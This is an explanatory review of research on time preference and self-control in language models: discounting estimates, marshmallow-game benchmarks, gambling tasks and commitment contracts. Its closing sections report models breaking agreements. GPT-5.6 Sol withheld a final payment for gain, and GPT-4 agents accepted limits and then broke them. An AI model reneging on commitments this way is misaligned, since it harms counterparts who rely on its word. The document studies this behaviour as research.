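A hyperbola doesn't have a separate number for present bias, but the beta-delta formula does. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated it for seven models: five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. In each of 100 sessions per model, they asked what sum in one year, X, would be as attractive as $100 now, and what sum in ten years, Y, would be. The formula gives

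100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y

Dividing one equation by the other gives

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

The nine years between the two later sums therefore determine δ. Whatever discounting in the first year δ cannot account for goes into β.

Estimates of β and δ were higher for the models than for people in almost all of the 53 countries compared, which suggests that the models are less present-biased and more patient. Some estimates were too high to make sense in the usual discounting model. Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for four models, meaning that a reward gains value the longer it is delayed, and a median β of 1.13 for Gemini. They take both results as evidence of poor reasoning.

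The claim about δ conflicts with the paper's own summary of the answers. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. Every model's median was therefore higher for ten years than for one, and no pair of amounts within those ranges gives a δ above 0.97.

Gemini's β is easier to explain. If a model equates $100 today with $100 in a year and with $300 in ten years, its δ is 0.885 and its β is 1.13. That implies no discounting over the first year and about 11.5 percent a year after that. This is the opposite of present bias, but it may only mean that the model treated the one-year question as a request for an equal sum.

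The other answers look like interest calculations, even though the prompt said that no calculation was needed. The median answer for a ten-year wait was $259, which is what $100 becomes at 10 percent compound interest. For one year, the median was $105, or 5 percent interest. A model that used 5 percent for the short question and 10 percent for the long one would get a β of 1.05. If it swapped the two rates, it would get 0.95 and look slightly present-biased. Neither β would measure the pull of immediate money. Two questions are too few to separate a special weight on the present from an inconsistent choice of interest rate.

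### Choices that fit no curve

Every estimate so far assumes that a model wants more money for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* checked this assumption in open models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. For each model, it estimated the probability of choosing the later reward as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where d is the delay between the two rewards, r is the percentage by which the later one is larger, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An orderly chooser has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so that a longer delay makes waiting less likely and a larger premium makes it more likely.

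Most of the models, including several that wrote out their reasoning first, did not require larger premiums for longer delays. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the fitted surface implied smaller premiums for longer delays. A discount curve cannot describe such a model, so a β estimated from its answers would be meaningless. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays both with and without written reasoning, although reasoning changed the size of those premiums.

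In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the smaller Qwen model was more orderly. That experiment changed only the later sum within each question, while this one also compared answers across delays, and a model can respond sensibly to the amounts but still handle delays badly.

The questions in *Sparks of Rationality* also included near and distant versions of the same pair of payments. The fitted surface uses only the gap between the two payments, so both versions count as the same wait for the same premium, and any difference between the answers is averaged out. Comparing the answers to the two versions could show whether the models' preferences reverse, but the published results do not report them separately.

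### The same pair with a delay added

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes the second kind of test in a survey of 30 biases in 20 models. One version of the question offered a smaller reward immediately or a larger one later. The other moved both rewards far into the future but kept the same gap between them. The question appeared in 200 business settings, with five tests in each. Models answered the two versions in separate sessions, so they could not see their first answer when giving the second. They could reason freely before choosing a point on a seven-point scale.

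The score for each test is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. It is positive when the model is more patient about the distant pair and negative when it is less patient. Random answers give an average score of zero because reversals in the two directions cancel out, which keeps noise from being mistaken for present bias.

The 20 models averaged 0.24, but it is hard to tell from this average how often they reversed. A move from one end of the scale to the other scores 6/7, or about 0.86, so a model could average 0.24 by reversing completely in 28 percent of tests and not at all in the rest. It could also get about the same score by moving from 4 to 3 every time, without ever switching from a clear preference for one reward to a clear preference for the other. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored highest, and its average of 0.80 is so close to the maximum that it must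 have reversed strongly in most tests. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a single version of the test. They asked each model to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and told it to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. They ran this prompt 100 times on each model and counted an answer as human-like if the model chose the $100 today in the first pair but the $110 in the second.

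Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer all 100 times, Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times, and GPT-4 never did. These results are too regular to be noise, but they may not reveal much about how the models choose in general. The $100 and $110 come from a standard 2002 review of research on time preference, so a model could be repeating the answer that usually follows the question. Both pairs also appear in one prompt, which makes the intended contrast easy to spot.

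Gemini 1.5 Pro's results differ greatly between the two tests. It reversed every time on the textbook question but scored only 0.15 in Malberg and colleagues' business settings, equivalent to a complete reversal in 15% of tests. Its result on one famous question is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on others. The gap doesn't prove that Gemini was repeating a textbook, because the tests also differ in their rewards, their answer scales and whether the model sees both pairs at once.

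### Whether larger models reverse more

Bini and colleagues also compared models by age and size. On six questions about preferences, advanced models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older models of similar size. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, the advanced models made human-like errors about 33 percentage points less often. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers.

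This would fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more hyperbolic curves. But only one of the six preference questions was about time, and the others were about risk or unknown odds. Malberg and colleagues' scores allow a more direct check, because their survey included both a smaller and a larger model from several developers.

| Model family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
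|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | GPT-4o | 0.22 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.11 | 405B | 0.38 |
| Mistral | Small | 0.23 | Large | 0.22 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | Flash | 0.29 | Pro | 0.15 |
| Google Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.35 | 27B | 0.18 |
| Microsoft WizardLM-2 | 7B | 0.26 | 8x22B | 0.02 |

The larger model scored higher in two families and lower in three, and the two Mistral models scored almost the same. Size therefore doesn't have a consistent effect on this test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers made long written reasoning a standard part of their strongest systems.

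Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors reduced human-like answers to the six preference questions by only about four percentage points. Models also labelled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and the answers they labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. However, a model's label for its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

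### What a hyperbolic curve proves

A model may have no special preference for immediate rewards even if its answers fit a hyperbola perfectly. Research on people suggests at least two other possible causes of the same curve.

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) gave people two matching tasks. In one, people valued money that would arrive after a delay. In the other, they valued money that would be paid immediately, but only after being reduced by a stated percentage a stated number of times. Every question in the second task had a correct answer, and the correct answers formed an exponential curve. People's answers instead formed nearly the same hyperbolic curve in both tasks, and their errors in the second task predicted their choices in the first.

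Nobody has to wait in the second task, so impatience cannot explain the curve there. People find it hard to value a sum that shrinks repeatedly. They subtract too much when it shrinks a few times and too little when it shrinks many times. If they make the same errors with delays, they will look present-biased even if they give no extra weight to the present.

The second explanation makes the curve reasonable. Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, considered a reward that might disappear before it arrives, for example because the person who promised it goes bankrupt. If the risk in each period is constant and known, the chance of still getting the reward falls exponentially with the delay. If the risk is constant but unknown, the decline is not exponential.

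Suppose half of all payers are perfectly reliable, and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of defaulting in any month. A promise then has a 75 percent chance of lasting one month, a 62.5 percent chance of lasting two, and about a 56 percent chance of lasting three. The chance never drops below 50 percent. Most unreliable payers default early, so a promise that has lasted several months probably comes from a reliable one.

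Sozou showed that one kind of uncertainty gives an exact hyperbola. Let λ be the unknown risk per unit of time, and suppose that higher values of λ are exponentially less likely, with an average of k. The chance that the reward survives until time t is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

Multiplying this by the size of the reward gives the formula for hyperbolic discounting. It describes someone who values money equally at all dates but doesn't know how much to trust the promise.

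### Three ways to the same answers

In a question from Bini and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus chose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. At least three different kinds of chooser would make the same choices.

The first has present bias, with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting. The second has no present bias and does not discount for delay, but it is unsure what any delayed sum is worth. It averages the stated amount with a guess of half that amount, so it values $110 tomorrow at $82.50. It values money available today in full. The third follows Sozou's formula, with k equal to 0.2 a day.

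The last column of the table shows what happens if 30 days pass, both payments are still on offer, and the chooser knows it.

| Chooser | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | The distant pair after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 100 against 77: takes $100 | 70 against 77: prefers $110 | 100 against 77: takes $100 |
| Unsure how to value a delay | 100 against 82.5: takes $100 | 75 against 82.5: prefers $110 | 100 against 82.5: takes $100 |
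| Unsure of the risk | 100 against 91.7: takes $100 | 14.3 against 15.3: prefers $110 | 100 against 106.9: waits for $110 |

The chooser who is unsure of the risk keeps to its plan because thirty days without a default lower its estimate of the average daily risk from 0.2 to about 0.03. It never changes its mind about the distant pair, even though its two original answers look like a preference reversal. The first two choosers abandon the plan, but only the present-biased one does so because it gives extra weight to immediate money.

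For Claude 3 Opus, neither risk nor the difficulty of valuing a delay is a very convincing alternative to present bias on this question. For risk to justify taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow, the chance of the payment failing within a day would have to be more than one in 11, and a one-day delay is easy to value. Recognition of a famous example remains a simpler explanation than present bias or either alternative.

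Both alternatives are more plausible for GPT-4o in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. The prompt did not guarantee payment, and promises of money up to five years away carry an unknown risk, which came up in GPT-4's responses in Goli and Singh's experiment. GPT-4o also had to account for delays of up to 60 months and answer with a single letter, without writing out any calculation. But larger models moved away from the exponential in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. Larger models are usually better at arithmetic, so they should have moved closer to the exponential if errors produced the hyperbola.

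Two changes to the prompt would help separate these explanations. Researchers could say that the money is already in a protected account, which should flatten the curve if the model was allowing for default. They could also copy Enke, Graeber and Oprea and remove the delay, for example by offering a choice between $1,000 and an amount that starts at $3,000 and is reduced by 2 percent 60 times, with either paid immediately. The second option is worth about $893. If a model still produced a hyperbola over many such questions, the cause would be faulty calculation, since there would be no delay to discount.

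A researcher who wanted to ask a language model again later would have to put its earlier choice in the prompt and say that 30 days have passed. The model might then repeat that choice because it tends to stay consistent with the prompt, or reverse it because the prompt resembles a story about temptation.

Offering to remove the $100 in advance could also help tell the choosers apart. The one that is unsure of the risk expects to keep to its plan, so it would pay nothing to have the $100 removed. None of the six teams made this offer to a model.

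## Repeated choices with an immediate reward on offer

A person who chooses $120 in a month over $100 today decides only once, and the money arrives even if they later regret the choice. Self-control usually requires turning down a reward repeatedly while it stays within reach. A sequence of choices tests this better than a single question, because the immediate reward is still on offer after each decision to wait, and accepting it once ends the wait.

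Psychologists know this design from the marshmallow test, which Walter Mischel and colleagues ran at Stanford in the early 1970s. A preschool child sat alone with a treat and could have it at any time or wait and get two. Researchers have given language models a version of this test, along with tasks involving a losing slot machine and a job search.

### Twenty chances to take the marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, turned the marshmallow test into a text game. They told each agent that it had one marshmallow and could eat it at any time, but would get two if it held out for 20 minutes. At each of 20 steps, the agent saw how many minutes had passed and the game so far, then had to answer "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, and waiting until the end earned 2. The minutes existed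 only as text in the prompt, so the agent gave up nothing by waiting.

The researchers varied four things. They told the agent that it was a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. They told it that it craved sweets, liked them or was neutral about them, or didn't mention sweets. Some agents could see what other agents were doing. Some had to ask themselves questions before answering, while others could choose whether to. The researchers tested the 64 combinations on eight models, for a total of 84,540 runs.

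The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Most are small and all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

Under the beta-delta formula, an agent with fixed discounting should eat at the first step or not at all. An agent with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting values the two marshmallows at 1.4, which beats the one on the table. It faces the same comparison at every step, so it never eats. An agent with a β below 0.5 eats at once. If δ is below 1, waiting only becomes more attractive as the end approaches. An agent that waits for ten steps and then eats therefore either is choosing with some noise or has changed in some way since the start.

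### When the agents gave in

Overall, 17.6 percent of agents ate early, and 6.2 percent did so at their first choice. (The raw count is 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6 percent. The higher figure is probably an average over conditions with unequal numbers of runs.)

Bogdanov and colleagues analysed the timing with tools that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The survival curve, which shows the share of agents still waiting after each step, falls from 100 to about 94 percent at the first step and ends at about 82 percent. The hazard is the chance that an agent still waiting will eat at a given step. If 6 of 100 agents eat at the first step and 1 of the remaining 94 eats at the second, the hazard drops from 6 percent to about 1 percent.

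The pooled hazard spikes at the start and then stays low. The average run lasted 16.5 steps. Since about 82 percent of runs lasted the full 19 or 20, the runs that ended early must have lasted fewer than five steps on average. The paper also gives a median of 17 steps for the agents that ate, which is incompatible with an average below five and probably describes all runs.

The models differed widely in how often and when they ended early. The researchers classified the reasons that agents gave in 13,780 early endings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 account for 57 percent of these endings, while Claude 3 Haiku accounts for 267 and GPT-4o mini for 15. The hazard was low throughout for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and high at the start for Gemini and DeepSeek. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it was high at the start and rose again in the last six steps. These groupings are loose,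 as the paper puts Qwen3-235B in the low-hazard group in one place and the early-spike group in another.

### Personas and self-questioning

The description of the agent had the largest effect. At any given step, the odds that an agent still waiting would eat were 8.65 times as high for child personas as for adults, and 5.60 times as high for senior personas. For illustration, suppose an adult has a 0.3 percent chance of eating at each step, which adds up to about 6 percent over 20 steps. A child would then have a chance of about 2.5 percent per step, or 40 percent over the whole game.

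Agents whose prompt said nothing about sweets had about a quarter of the odds of eating early that agents told they craved sweets had. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, almost every agent waited to the end. The models therefore showed hardly any impatience in the bare game. Most of the early eating depended on a prompt that described someone who might be expected to eat, as in an earlier role-play of the marshmallow test with GPT-4. The researchers warn that persona effects may reflect objectives that the prompt created.

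*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion experiment by the same team, used 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Agents gave in more often with this model, with 12.5 percent eating at the start and 24.1 percent in all. The child persona also had a stronger effect, with an odds ratio of 66 relative to adults.

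Compulsory self-questioning, which the team expected to help agents wait, raised the odds of eating by 10 percent across the eight models and by 42 percent for Gemini alone. The share of Gemini agents that lasted to the end fell from 77.6 to 74.1 percent. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to the treat. In Mischel's experiments, children who thought about how the treat would taste gave in sooner. But the result could also have arisen without anything like attention to a temptation, because a model that has to write more at every step has more chances to produce a stray argument for eating.

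### Whether seeing others eat matters

The two papers seem to disagree about whether seeing peers makes an agent more likely to give in. Manakina and colleagues concluded that it does, after finding that isolated agents had 22 percent lower odds of eating at each step than agents that could see one another. Bogdanov and colleagues found a difference of 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

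Differences between the samples explain part of this. The larger dataset probably includes the smaller one, since both contain 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of early endings for Gemini. If so, the peer effect disappeared when the team added seven other models. The effect may be specific to Gemini, or other models may respond to peers in the opposite way.

The apparent size of the peer effect also depends on the measure. In the Gemini experiment, 76.3 percent of isolated agents lasted to the end, compared with 75.4 percent of those with visible peers. In the larger study, the figures were 82.2 and 82.7 percent. An odds ratio can look large even when outcomes barely change, because it compares agents with the same persona, and many personas made the outcome nearly certain. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of eating at each step, cutting its odds by 22 percent lowers its chance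 of eating during the game from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. The same cut makes almost no difference to an agent with a 50 percent chance at each step, because it will almost certainly eat at some point anyway.

Both analyses also compare agents that could see peers with agents that couldn't, regardless of what the peers were doing. If agents copy peers who wait as well as peers who eat, the two effects could cancel out. To test for contagion, the researchers would need to control how many peers eat and when.

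### The reasons models wrote

Each agent wrote down its thoughts before it acted. Bogdanov and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sort the thoughts that came just before eating into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200. The main reason for eating was impulse or craving in 37 percent of cases and weighing costs and benefits in 34 percent. In another 13 percent, the thoughts were about what the agent should do or was allowed to do, and in 11 percent they were about tiredness or boredom.

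The reasons agents gave for eating changed over the game. In the first six steps, 43 percent of the agents that ate cited impulse. In the last six, only 16 percent did, while 42 percent cited costs and benefits and 20 percent cited fatigue. These models have no known resource that waiting could use up, though the pattern resembles a person's willpower running down. The arguments from costs and benefits are also weakest late in the game, when an agent needs only a few more steps to double its reward. Bogdanov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models have learned how people write about self-control. They add that some reasons become available only as the game goes on, since an agent can't complain of a long wait at the first step.

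The reasons given also fit the personas. Child personas cited impulse in 54 percent of cases, and senior personas cited costs and benefits in 64 percent. One would expect this if the model first predicts how a character would behave and then writes that character's thoughts.

If eating came from a conflict between motives, one might expect agents to argue with themselves. Just over 1 percent of thoughts contained both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating, although the researchers' word-matching rule would miss subtler conflicts. Such contradictions were somewhat more common in thoughts with many reasoning words, and the researchers take this as a sign that more reasoning goes with more inconsistency. However, the correlation is only 0.04, and the reasoning words include "but" and "although", which any text that mentions both sides is likely to use.

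### Gambling with a self-set target

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time. Every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. Before each round, the model could bet or stop and keep its money. Self-control in this game means stopping, but stopping is both the better option and the immediate one, so the game doesn't measure discounting. Some prompts told the model to set its own target and base its decisions on it, so the game can still show whether a model keeps to its own plan.

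Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed $10 stake and 1,600 in which it chose any stake from $5 to $100 that it could afford. Both sets used 32 prompts. A second game offered a safe exit and three gambles that each lost 10 percent on average but differed in risk. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, $10 stake | Slot machine, free stake | Gambles, no target prompt | Gambles, own target |
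|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

Models that choose their own bets can go bankrupt more easily, because a model that bets $100 can lose everything in one round. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both groups had the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. On average across three commercial models, the group that could choose still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though it bet less per round.

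The free group mostly went bankrupt because it kept playing. With a fixed stake of $70, GPT-4o mini never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose a smaller stake, it always bet again. A test on Llama 3.1 8B also suggests that continued play led to bankruptcy when the model could change its stake. The bankruptcy rate was 2 percent when the experimenters set a $70 stake and 5 percent when the model chose a stake once and had to keep it, but 85 percent when the model could choose again every round.

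These results depend heavily on the prompt. The matched control used a prompt with additions that included the instruction to set a target and a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. Without the five additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either group.

In the game with three gambles, telling the models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent across the six models. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models. Telling the models to maximise the reward, without a target, made no difference on average.

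Models that set targets often raised them during play, in 25 to 37 percent of games by a strict count of explicitly stated targets. Some did so after reaching their original target. This is the closest thing in these experiments to an agent abandoning its own plan. However, nothing held the models to their targets, so the targets were not binding commitments.

The prompts' wording may also have encouraged the revisions. In later rounds, the slot-machine prompt repeated the instruction to set a target. In the other game, GPT-4o mini had $200 in round seven and wrote that it would aim for at least $500. A model that has to name a target when it already holds $200 can hardly name less than that, so a raised target may only show that the model answered the question again.

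Lee and colleagues tested one form of imitation by adding an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so the models weren't simply copying a pattern in the prompt, though they may still have been imitating gamblers' stories from their training. An instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and free stakes in every model that had such a gap, so the behaviour depends partly on how a model interprets its task.

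### Holding out for a better job

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, used a task in which waiting means giving up an immediate wage. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. It can accept the offer and earn that wage for life, or refuse it, collect the benefit and see another offer the next day. The worker also has a small, stated chance of dying each day.

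A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its discount factor. The paper calls this factor β, but it is the ordinary δ and not a measure of present bias. At the lowest acceptable wage w, leaving out the risk of death,

w − b = δ/(1 − δ) × (average gain over w from the next offer)

where b is the benefit and the average counts an offer below w as a gain of zero. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and offers are equally likely to be $150 or $250. Accepting $150 gives up a half chance of an extra $100 a day, an average gain of $50. The formula then gives 50 = 50δ/(1 − δ), so a worker who is just willing to take $150 has a δ of 0.5.

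The average estimates of δ, the daily discount factor, mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 for the eight open models tested. Taken literally, even 0.8 is absurdly low, since it makes $100 in a month worth 12 cents today. The prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income, which leaves little reason to discount beyond the risk of death. A worker with a δ of 0.8 behaves as if any job would last about five days. The estimates therefore seem to reflect a failure to think far ahead more than a preference for early money.

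The estimated discount factors were also unstable. For a given model and wording, they typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 around their average as the wages and benefits changed. Cook and colleagues then described the same problem as the sale of a financial asset. The estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 was 0.46 higher with the job wording than with the asset wording, while the estimate for Phi 4 was 0.38 lower. Many models had identified the job version as a well-known economics problem, so some of their apparent patience may reflect textbook knowledge. Mistral's smallest model accepted almost every offer, even some below the benefit, and no discount factor could describe its choices.

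Personas made little difference in this task. They were short biographies, such as one of a married secretary in Dallas, and gave no direct hint about patience. The marshmallow prompts described a child or a craving for sweets, which gives a model much more guidance on how to act.

### Giving in without temptation

A lapse in a long sequence looks like weakness of will, but several duller processes would produce it too. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, offer a way to write them down. They studied three games about sharing money and resources, not marshmallows. Their formula separates what an agent values from the ways its choices can go wrong. With two options, the chance of eating at a given step is

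P(eat) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full + ω × p_one] + ε/2

Here p_full is the chance of eating when the agent considers the whole game, and p_one is the chance when it looks only one step ahead. The agent looks one step ahead with probability ω and answers at random with probability ε. Both p_full and p_one also account for discounting, imprecise comparison of the options and a habit of repeating the last action.

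An agent that considers the whole game waits, because 2 is more than 1, while one that looks only one step ahead eats, because eating earns 1 now and waiting earns nothing yet. If an agent looks only one step ahead at 1 percent of steps and otherwise chooses perfectly, its hazard is 1 percent. An agent that instead answers at random at 2 percent of steps has the same hazard, since half of its random answers are "I wait". The two agents differ only at the last choice, where the reward for waiting is one step away, so the sometimes short-sighted agent always waits, while the sometimes random one still eats 1 percent of the time.

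A hazard of 1 percent sounds negligible, but it adds up over 20 steps:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182

About 18 percent of agents would eat early without temptation, almost exactly the share that did so in the eight-model experiment. The experiment's total is therefore not evidence that a model struggled to wait.

The timing is more informative. The table compares the measured shares with three invented processes, none of which involves a pull toward the treat.

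| | Ate at first choice | Ate later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, eight models (Bogdanov and colleagues) | 6.2% | 11.4% | 17.6% |
| Measured, Gemini only (Manakina and colleagues) | 12.5% | 11.6% | 24.1% |
| Constant 1% hazard | 1.0% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| 6.2% at first, then 0.7% a step | 6.2% | 11.7% | 17.9% |
| 15% of agents at 40% a step, the rest at 0.15% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 17.5% |

A constant hazard does not fit the data, because it predicts that 1 percent of agents eat at the first choice, about a sixth of the measured share. A habit of repeating the last answer would explain the mismatch. At the first choice there is no answer to repeat, but every later prompt contains at least one "I wait", which makes a model that tends to continue patterns more likely to wait again. If this habit multiplied the odds of waiting by about ten, the hazard would fall from 6.2 percent at the first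 choice to 0.7 percent at later ones.

The last row of the table has no habit and no change over time, but some agents are much more likely to eat than others. Those agents drop out first, leaving the patient ones. Such large differences are realistic, since a quarter of the agents had a child persona. A pull toward the treat that fades after the first refusal would give a similar curve, so the pooled spike is consistent with both explanations. Hazards for one model with one persona would at least remove the effect of mixing different agents.

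The late rise in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small is harder to explain away, because something must change during the game to produce it. The overall hazard from a mixture of constant hazards can only decline over time, and a habit of repeating "I wait" would not make eating more likely near the end. Discounting predicts that eating becomes less likely, because the remaining wait keeps shrinking.

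One candidate is drift, in which a model loses track of its instructions as its context grows. Manakina and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do worse on tasks with many turns. In the larger experiment, agents that misunderstood the rules did so mainly late in the game, which fits drift, although these agents were only 1.6 percent of the classified cases. Researchers could test for drift by starting some agents at step 15 with a short prompt saying that 15 minutes have passed, and comparing them with agents that have the full transcript.

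Abels and colleagues fitted their formula to choices by Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in games of one to five rounds. The formula predicted held-out choices better than a model of a perfect planner did, even when they estimated the planner's preferences from the same data. Some of what looks like a preference in repeated choices is therefore probably imperfect decision-making. They caution that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from imperfect decision-making. A low contribution to a shared fund, for example, could come from selfishness, discounting or a failure to look ahead.

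## What happens when models are offered commitment

Searches of the research literature have found no published experiment that offered a language model a way to restrict its own later choices for self-control, though one may have escaped notice. The marshmallow games are the closest in subject. Manakina and colleagues cite the economics of commitment, and of naive and sophisticated agents, as background to their version, but their agents could only wait or eat. An offer at the start to lock the marshmallow in a box for 20 minutes would have made the game a test of demand for commitment.

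Researchers have let models sign agreements with one another, and some call them commitment devices. But an agreement with someone else can benefit even an agent with perfect self-control, because it changes what the other party does. In experiments, people accept restrictions for reasons that have little to do with self-control, and turn them down even when they have a self-control problem. A test for a model would have to account for both behaviors.

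### Agreements between models

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave GPT-4 agents commitment devices in several games. In the simplest, two coconut sellers each set a low or a high price. They earn $20 each if both choose the low price and $10 each if both choose the high one. If their prices differ, the seller with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. The high price always earns a seller $10 more than the low one, whatever the other seller does, so two self-interested sellers both choose it and earn $10 each.

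Before setting a price, a seller could propose a contract requiring whoever chose the high price to pay the other a penalty. In a sample run, GPT-4 proposed a penalty of $15. A seller who broke the contract while the other kept it would earn $15 ($30 minus the penalty), less than the $20 from keeping it. With the contract in force, both sellers choose the low price and each is $10 better off.

A seller with perfect self-control has good reason to sign this contract, but only because the other seller signs too. If the penalty applied to one seller alone, the other would keep choosing the high price, and the restricted seller would earn nothing instead of $10. Commitment for self-control, by contrast, can be worth having even when there are no other players, because it protects the agent from its own later choices.

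GPT-4 agents used these contracts well in the simple games and less well in a more complex one called Harvest. Four agents moved around a grid collecting apples, which grew back faster when other apples were nearby. Under the contract, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four neighbours had to pay the others a penalty. With contracts, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, and the total harvest rose by a third. Yan and colleagues ran only five games of each kind, so these figures are rough.

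Several times, GPT-4 agents proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples, then picked those apples anyway and paid the penalty. Agents running on GPT-3 and Claude declined contracts more often and rarely did this. GPT-4's behaviour resembles that of a partly naive person who agrees to a restriction and then breaks it, but the agents may have misread the map or decided that an apple was worth the penalty. The contract also restrained three competitors, so an agent could gain from signing even if it expected to pay occasional penalties. Yan and colleagues attribute the pattern to GPT-4's tendency to seek cooperation by changing its own behaviour. They don't report asking the agents what they expected to do.

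A one-player version of Harvest would be more informative. A single agent that picks too many apples today still has fewer tomorrow, so it has a reason to limit its own picking, and there are no other players whose picking it might want to limit. If it accepted a penalty that went to no one, that would be much closer to demand for commitment.

### How readily models sign, and how often they break their word

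In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares. Each step cost a chip of the matching colour, and on many boards at least one player needed chips that only the other had. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced the promises. Across six models, an average of 32 percent of promised payments failed because the model either refused to pay or had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

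When offered enforceable contracts, the models accepted them 86 percent of the time. Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest, at 67 percent. This may be because it was playing against a copy of itself that nearly always kept its promises, which would make a contract less useful. With only six models, though, the link between keeping promises and declining contracts could be a coincidence.

Models accepted contracts 86 percent of the time, but the contracts did not always improve their results. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, that player scored no better with a contract covering particular squares than with no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time with no contract, 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language and 79 percent with a contract that software carried out. The ordinary-language contracts rarely covered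 everything the players needed, yet models often cited them as a reason not to trade further. Models may therefore accept a restriction without working out whether it will help them.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that examines broken agreements more closely. It tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, as a caterer and a customer who negotiated prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language and then carried out the agreement over 11 weeks. They agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, though about 15 percent of these contracts were not good for both sides.

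To measure compliance separately from negotiating skill, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and paired each model with a program that kept its side of the contract unless the model broke it first. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It scored 366 on average, higher than the 344 for a program that kept its contracts. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't reduce breaches. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

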